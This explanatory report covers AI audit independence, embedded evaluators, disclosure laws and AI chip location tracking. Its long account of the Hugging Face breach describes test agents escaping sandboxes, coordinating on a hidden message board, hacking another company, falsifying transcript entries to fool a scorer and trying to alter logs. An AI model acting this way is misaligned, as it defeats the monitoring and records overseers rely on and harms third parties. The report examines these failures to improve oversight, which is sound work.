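The collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. AI evaluators are funded partly by philanthropy and partly by the companies they assess. They also need those companies' permission to examine the next model, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have a third party audit their compliance each year, as Charnock and colleagues note, but the developers still hire the auditors themselves.

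In September 2026 more than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum. Under its conditions, AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. The signatories also ask companies to admit several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree.

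These rules remove the crudest incentives, but an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. Other professions limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, often to 10 or 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, an auditor needs at least seven clients of equal size, and at 10 per cent it needs ten. A firm that specialises in frontier AI may struggle to find that many. Insurers, regulators or a common industry fund could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues think insurers have a particularly good reason to want accurate findings, but found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and don't recommend one.

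They do recommend accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. An equivalent for AI could set standards, have a second auditor repeat some audits, and withdraw accreditation from auditors that did poor work.

Accreditation could worsen a shortage of auditors. The specialist organisations probably employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI, and many experts own shares in the companies they would examine. The paper suggests barring lead auditors from directly owning such shares but letting other experts contribute if they disclose theirs.

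An oversight board would need legislation, and the industry or a government might capture it. One proposal would give outsiders a large share of the seats and let several governments appoint and remove members. That would help, but financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest despite having an oversight board. Fixed standards also give companies a target to aim at, and standards bodies can take years to revise standards that AI developers make obsolete in months.

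### Evidence prepared for the visit

A company that knows an audit is coming can tidy its records, choose its most cautious model for testing and brief its staff. The auditor's best defence is to decide what to examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, draw random samples of logs and widen the inquiry when they find something odd. Companies would promise not to keep the test questions or train on them, and auditors could plant marked text in the questions to check later whether a company had broken that promise. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as an option.

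Random samples can't reveal a training run that the company never recorded, so the auditor would still need to check how the company used its computing power or hear from a whistleblower. Test results can also be misleading, even if the company has been honest, because the model can detect a test and behave better than usual.

Auditors also need to check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They can compare statistical "fingerprints" of the two models' outputs, but researchers don't yet know how reliably this detects small changes to the weights, and have hardly studied whether it can detect changes to the instructions or filters around the model.

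### Findings that expire

An accurate audit can become misleading within days because developers change their systems often. Brundage and colleagues propose that every certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and become invalid when one of them changes. Auditors would examine aspects that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor the settings continuously.

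Deciding which changes matter is difficult. If every update suspended the certificate, a developer might never have a valid one, and auditors would spend their time on trivial changes. Counting only large updates would let a company change the system completely through many small ones. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for what is material, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. Continuous monitoring also creates another monitoring system, and someone has to check its code, inputs and operators. Changes that are easy to define, such as turning off a meter or raising the 5 per cent margin, would be a sensible place to start.

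### Embedded and external auditors

One way to keep findings current is for the auditors to stay. Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months with access similar to an employee's, much as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Charnock and colleagues describe the first case in frontier AI. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. (METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later worked inside OpenAI to investigate a security breach.)

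Such faults would be hard to find from outside, because the monitors run on internal systems that the public can't query. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a company's risks depend on its procedures as well as its models, including whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how it responds to their alarms. An auditor who only tests the finished product can't check either of these.

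In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI named its first four on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to the organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

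Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they will do but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise. OpenAI and the evaluator set the scope of each assessment together. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but it cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

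Under a further rule, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks and rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that only an embedded evaluator can collect. Apollo may still tell readers when OpenAI has refused to attest to something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

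Independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public can't rely on it as it could on an independent audit.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving embedded evaluators firmer rights. The evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors, and the company would have to explain any refusal. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months and say whether redactions affected its conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board, and eventually to a government body if the company failed to act.

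Even with those rights, embedded evaluators work beside the people they are judging, and the company can remove them by withdrawing its consent. Each company will also have few of them, so problems that one team misses may go unnoticed. External auditors see less, but a company can't easily exclude them from a public product, and many groups can repeat the same test and compare results.

The experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest how to divide the work between external and embedded auditors. External auditors with enough queries and computing power can answer many questions about what a system does, such as whether it treats two groups differently. Embedded auditors are worth their cost and the risk to their independence when the system's output isn't enough to answer the question, such as when an auditor needs to know whether a monitor's readings came from the right machines. Someone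 still has to give external auditors the resources they need. Companies often limit how many queries an evaluator can make, and evaluators have far smaller computing budgets than developers, so auditors today can be short of access, data and computing power at the same time.

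## What must AI companies log and disclose, and what did the Hugging Face breach show?

Embedded auditors can work inside an AI company only with its consent. When something goes wrong, outsiders learn what the law requires the company to disclose and what it chooses to tell them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's side of the incident comes from documents that OpenAI published voluntarily and an investigation it agreed to.

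### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed in September, was the first law of its kind in the United States. As enacted, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the data-centre example. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Document | Deadline | Who holds the full version | What the public sees |
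|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Review at least once a year | The company | A version with redactions |
| Report on a new model | By the model's release | The company | A version with redactions |
| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Usually every three months | The company and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | The company and the Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with other public bodies | Anonymised information, once a year |

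A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so a court could later check whether the redactions were justified. But the law doesn't require anyone to routinely compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

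California exempts reports to the state from its public records law because the Legislature believed publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Developers and members of the public can file them confidentially through the Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The first anonymised report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

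SB 53 does not require developers to log what their models do. An incident report must include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, so a company can comply without showing the state any logs. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold.

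SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). Verification is weak because the law doesn't require outside audits. An earlier bill would have required them every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. At a hearing in August 2026, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reported.

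### Europe and New York

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Their suppliers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Regulators can demand to see these logs, but the public can't. The rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

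The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it send a full safety report on each such model to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It lets them redact what they publish for reasons such as protecting trade secrets and public safety.

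### The warnings before the breach

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them away from the internet and from each other.

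The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and then a way to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. According to its technical report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software store. They took the store offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days later.

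The monitoring tools detected part of the problem at least twice before the breach, but the people responding to the alerts misjudged it, which a better detection rule alone would not have fixed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise at the time how significant the agents' messages were.

During the breach, the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test to what their agents were doing, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

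On 19 July an alert about its own systems led OpenAI to investigate further. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could connect the incidents quickly because each had kept its own records.

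### What OpenAI published

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, a day after making the connection. It gave more detail in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. OpenAI was not required to publish that much detail, according to Platformer.

The report includes facts that embarrass OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* took its main story from these facts, including the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. The report also disclosed that agents had been able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

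Forlini found that the report left out the exact prompt OpenAI had used, any code, and the agents' messages that staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's account, published in July, included lines of code and evidence from its systems. There can be good security reasons for leaving out code, but they apply less clearly to the prompt, which would help outsiders judge how far the agents had departed from their instructions.

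### Three investigators and six days

After OpenAI's announcement, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then agreed to let outsiders study this one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation and its findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

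The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't query the research model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

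Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording an agent's written reasoning, its commands and their results. They also had a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test whether transcripts were still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had the transcripts of agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, though many of the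 transcripts had small gaps.

The two sides had agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they concealed it. Other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended and whether OpenAI had investigated it properly. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, left out the warnings in May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

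OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased other passages, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The report opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

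### False entries in the transcripts

Agents deliberately falsified results in at least 96 transcripts, or more than 7 per cent. Where they did, the transcript showed a different command from the one the computer had run, so an auditor who read only the transcript would have had a false account of what the agent did.

All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. In one, an agent replaced the expected word in the output with a word indicating that the result was fake. There were probably more falsifications, because the search software missed at least one known case. More skilful ones would also have been harder to notice.

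The agents apparently changed their transcripts to fool an automated scorer. They had worked out how to produce the benchmark's answers without solving its problems, and they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, though OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. Whenever the agents' written reasoning gave a motive for the changes, it was to deceive the scorer, never people. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but a human investigator would have read the same false entries.

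Some agents also tried to change the record after the fact by altering log files they could reach, but the transcripts the investigators read didn't come from those files. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful edit of the underlying record. They couldn't rule one out, because it might have erased the evidence that it happened, and because agents gained wider access to OpenAI's systems after the period covered by the study.

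Agents may also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since they had regained administrator control of the system that held it a day earlier. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, because they had seen only failed attempts to do so and little reason for agents to try.

Another weakness was that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens. The agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators caught mistakes in the agents' work, including one that had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They didn't notice the agents lying, but weren't confident that they would have. A regulator in the same position should use a model from another developer, or at least have one repeat part of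 the analysis.

### Was it a real investigation?

The main criticism is that the investigation's scope left out OpenAI's own conduct. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but that their report barely covered OpenAI's organisational failures. He wanted to know what OpenAI knew, and when. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within the dates set for the investigation, but the investigators had agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

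The right to redact is a second concern, and OpenAI's control over future access may matter even more. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

They also call the investigation an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in during its own inquiry, gave them transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and supplied more data when they asked. The final report describes unflattering behaviour and discloses the terms in enough detail for readers to criticise them. Without the investigation, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of the transcripts.

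The investigation is good evidence of how the agents behaved, because the researchers read the raw material and tested whether it was complete. But it offers almost no independent evidence about whether OpenAI's staff responded properly to the warnings. For that, the public still depends on OpenAI's report, which the investigators didn't see before publication and had no mandate to check.

Officials with legal powers may be able to fill that gap. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, Alabama's has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked the company to preserve its documents. The agreement with METR and Redwood does not prevent such inquiries, though voluntary access would set a bad precedent if companies could use it to delay them.

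### Why the breach didn't trigger California's law

On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three plainly don't fit:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
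- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

The fourth kind, which is harder to rule out, covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

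California's AI law excludes tests designed to bring out deception against the developer, while ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, was designed to measure hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes this kind of evaluation, but the statute's wording is narrower than that. If the law exempted every test, it would not have needed to specify which behaviour the test was meant to elicit.

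There are better arguments for the state's position. The agents mainly aimed their deception at an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI or subverting its monitoring. The reported damage was also far below $1 billion, although the law requires only that the deception showed an increased risk. A lawyer could reasonably reply that it did, because hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack and experimented with false records.

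The official gave that assessment 16 days before the public learned how many transcripts contained false results. In September the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but the office's statement doesn't address the fourth definition.

Even if the law had applied, the public would have learned little. OpenAI could have filed a short confidential report by early August, and the state's annual report would have included the breach without naming the company. An earlier warning might have been more useful. If companies had to report agents that reach the internet without permission, OpenAI's report on its discovery around 26 May would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack.

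In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal focused on conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but might not cover earlier signs that concerned only OpenAI's own systems.

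In September, Governor Newsom told California agencies to draw up new AI safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state released recommendations in November, including wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor's office, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet binding. By then Newsom had also signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors.

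### When the suspect keeps the records

Nobody has shown that OpenAI altered or hid a transcript. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no evidence to the contrary. But OpenAI created the records, stored them, ran the searches that selected them and decided what the public could read. If it had removed a damaging transcript from every system before the investigators arrived, they might not have been able to tell.

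Their best protection was comparing records. Tracing messages back to transcripts would have exposed a large gap in either set, and Hugging Face's records provided a check that OpenAI didn't control.

A tamper-evident log would have helped with the message board. If OpenAI had deposited a hash of the board's contents with an outside body every hour, investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed the older messages before 20 July. Such a log wouldn't have exposed the false entries in the 96 transcripts, because they were already false when the system recorded them. To catch those, OpenAI would have needed a second record of the commands that actually ran, kept where the agents couldn't reach it.

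The law could require this without making any log public. Developers could keep records of dangerous tests for a fixed period, file the hashes with a regulator as they create the records, and preserve everything once they discover an incident. An investigator with legal authority could then choose which records to open and which dates to examine. The company could still ask to redact trade secrets from the published report, but someone else would decide whether each redaction was justified.

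## Could a system for tracking AI chips be open to public checking?

People investigating the Hugging Face breach depended on OpenAI for most of their evidence. A regulator trying to locate an AI chip can rely less on the chip's owner, because it can send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the sender.

Interest in tracking AI chips comes mainly from US export controls, which since 2022 have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 such chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is very uncertain, because researchers have to extrapolate from the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a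 server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and it can be diverted at each sale.

### Timing the reply

Ping-based location verification works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key inside each chip and records the matching public key.
2. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a long random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
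4. The landmark stops the clock, checks the signature and works out how far away the chip could be.

If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds and signals travel at *v* kilometres per millisecond, the distance *d* satisfies

*d* ≤ *vt*/2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take indirect routes, routers add delay and signing takes time. Congestion can only lengthen a trip, so the landmark can repeat the test and use the shortest time.

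Suppose an exporter says that a chip is in Tokyo, where the regulator has a landmark. The nearest Chinese territory is almost 1,100 km away. Signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond through air or hollow fibres, so a cautious regulator would use that speed to calculate distance, rather than the slower speed of ordinary fibre.

| Shortest round trip | Greatest distance by ordinary fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Could the chip be in China? |
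|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Only with an unusually fast link |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

A smuggler with the same chip in Shanghai, about 1,760 km from Tokyo, can't get a reply back through ordinary fibre in less than 17.6 milliseconds. Slowing the reply down would only make the chip look farther away. The random number prevents the smuggler from preparing a signature in advance on a computer in Tokyo.

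The method needs landmarks in the right places. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could confirm that a chip was outside China only if the chip's reply came back within about 1.4 milliseconds by fibre. The time the chip takes to sign the reply might use up much of that. Inspectors may need to check chips near a border instead.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares timing with two more familiar methods. Satellite positioning (GPS) can locate a device to within 3 to 100 metres, but equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals, and it works poorly inside data centres. Methods that use nearby phone masts or wifi routers are accurate to within about 50 to 500 metres, and their results are also easy to fake. Timing is accurate only to within 10 to 1,000 km, which is often enough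 to identify a country.

The limit on distance holds only if the regulator assumes the fastest possible signal. A more ambitious system would estimate a chip's position from how long messages usually take. Suppose it treated a 10-millisecond round trip as meaning 500 km, because ordinary internet traffic is slow. An owner with a private fibre line could then get a reply from 900 km away in the same time, making the chip seem much closer. The owner could also shift the chip's apparent position by delaying replies to some landmarks and not others.

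IAPS therefore separated showing that a chip isn't in a forbidden country from the harder problem of locating it anywhere in the world. It thought chip companies should probably add the simpler check as soon as possible. It estimated that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and would probably need no new hardware.

### Stolen keys and dishonest servers

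Publishing this protocol helps a smuggler very little because, as Kerckhoffs recommended for ciphers, only the key has to stay secret. But anyone who extracts the chip's private key can load it onto a cheap computer in Tokyo, which will respond in the chip's place while the chip runs in Shanghai. The landmark would receive a valid signature after a short delay. Researchers extracted attestation keys from servers in 2025, so this attack is realistic, especially since a smuggler can work on the chip in private for as long as they like.

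In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), by its physical peculiarities instead of a stored key. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and small differences in how they behave can serve as a fingerprint. In what they describe as small-scale tests, their proof of concept recognised previously measured chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

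That is promising, but a small test can't show how often two chips in a large population would look the same. Suppose one pair in 10,000 is indistinguishable. A test of 50 chips compares 1,225 pairs, so it has almost a nine in ten chance of finding no such pair. Yet a smuggler with access to 10,000 chips could expect to find one that would pass for the smuggled chip. Researchers would also have to show that a fingerprint survives years of heavy use and that a faster computer can't imitate it. If knowing the fingerprint made imitation easier, the system would again depend on a secret, because the regulator would have to hide its reference measurements.

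The landmarks must also report delays accurately. The chip signs the random number, but the landmark measures the delay, so a corrupt server could report 5 milliseconds when the reply took 20. A single false report could clear a smuggled chip. The regulator can guard against this by requiring consistent results from two or more landmarks run by organisations with no reason to protect each other. Landmarks can also time one another, which would expose a server that is far from its stated location.

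A chip that is switched off can't reply. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, points out that timing checks leave a gap while chips are in transit or storage, which is when smugglers are likely to take them. The regulator would learn of the theft only when the chip missed its first check, and wouldn't know where the chip had gone.

### CSET compares the methods

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a comparison of ways to check where chips are. Feldgoise summarised it in an interview with Tavenner. The comparison covers five categories: physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and timing.

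CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, at first let companies choose any method that meets the criteria.

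The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that had passed. For each scenario, they modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks.

If sending inspectors to a site costs $20,000, visiting 500 sites once costs $10 million. That is more than ten times what IAPS thought a timing system would cost over several years, and the timing system could test every connected chip each day. But 10 million scenarios still come from one model, and running more won't test an assumption they all share. For example, if smugglers learned to copy keys, they could defeat thousands of pings at almost no extra cost, while an inspector would still find an empty rack.

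CSET accepts that ping-based checks have serious limitations and considers inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result. It also says that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost and risk would deter.

### Nvidia's open-source agent

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, already offers a service called Fleet Intelligence that helps customers keep track of the chips in their data centres. Customers who opt in install an agent, a small program that collects readings on the chips and sends them to Nvidia's service. Nvidia has published the source code of the agent but not of the service.

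A customer can read the agent's code to find out which readings it collects, where it sends them, and whether it accepts instructions from outside. They can also compile the program themselves and watch what data leaves the machine. These checks provide good evidence about the agent. But the agent gets its readings from the driver and the chip's built-in software, and the agent's code doesn't show whether those readings are accurate or whether the chip has other functions. It also doesn't show what Nvidia does with the data, how long the company keeps it, or who else can see it.

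The open code therefore gives customers a reason to trust Nvidia, but a regulator would still have little reason to trust what customers report. The agent runs on the customer's own machine, so a customer could alter the published code to send false readings. The regulator would need the chip itself to sign the readings, as it signs the reply to a ping.

Voluntary use is an even larger limitation. Smugglers won't install the agent, and many honest customers won't either, so its absence doesn't show that a chip was smuggled. If the law required every exported chip to report, one that didn't would stand out.

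### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill to require such reporting, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill would have required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with the chips. CSIS also asked whether foreign buyers would keep trusting American technology with such controls built in.

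The bill's supporters said from the start that the technology existed, but in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they had never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

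Foster's account is second-hand, but the published research agrees with it on the basic check. The association has a stronger case when it calls the system untested, because nobody has run one across millions of chips against smugglers trying to defeat it.

A committee of the House of Representatives approved a version of the bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" at the time. The department's options would include ping-based checks and "periodic on-site audits". Newsroom America also lists statements from the companies as an option. These would be much weaker evidence, because a company that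 had diverted its chips could lie.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects to the word "periodic" because it doesn't require visits to be random or at short notice. Operators might know when inspectors were coming, and could remove chips that shouldn't be there or borrow some to replace those they had sold. Nuclear inspectors use surprise visits to prevent this.

Rehman's criticism is sound, but the wording doesn't prevent the Commerce Department from ordering random inspections. The department could publish how many sites it will visit each year and keep only the selection secret, as in the random draws described earlier. It could also have inspectors check each chip's identity, which would make borrowed chips easier to spot. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, but they are upper limits, so the department could act sooner.

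By late 2026 Congress was negotiating whether to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December, before the House had voted on it. The text contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act among the measures included.

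Even perfect location tracking would miss one way around the controls, because it wouldn't show who uses or controls a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or be controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The defence bill tries to address this separately by telling the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips. Enforcing that rule would take records of customers' identities, which a location ping can't supply.

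### The dispute over back doors

China's government has its own reasons to distrust the chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in) in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any and said its chips should have no back doors, kill switches or spyware. A year later Beijing called the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence act a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

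The bill's supporters reply that it doesn't call for back doors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the law may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder how a chip works, such as a kill switch. The Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the quoted clause only stops officials from reading a requirement for them into the law and doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding one.

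Chinese officials can also point to researchers' proposals. IAPS suggests that regulators might eventually disable or slow down chips whose location they can't verify. It stresses that the check itself would only let owners prove roughly where their chips are and wouldn't allow intrusive monitoring. But if the law required the check, an owner who declined it would come under suspicion, so the choice wouldn't be entirely free.

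An open protocol can settle part of this dispute. A reply to a ping needs to contain only a signature, and the owner could route every reply through their own machine to check its format and length, much as the host of Simmons's seismometers could check each message. If the signature scheme leaves the chip no choice in how to sign, the reply itself has no room for stolen data. The owner could also delay each reply slightly to prevent the chip from hiding messages in the timing, but the delay would make the chip look farther away. At 200 km per millisecond, one extra millisecond in the round trip would add 100 km to the calculated distance.

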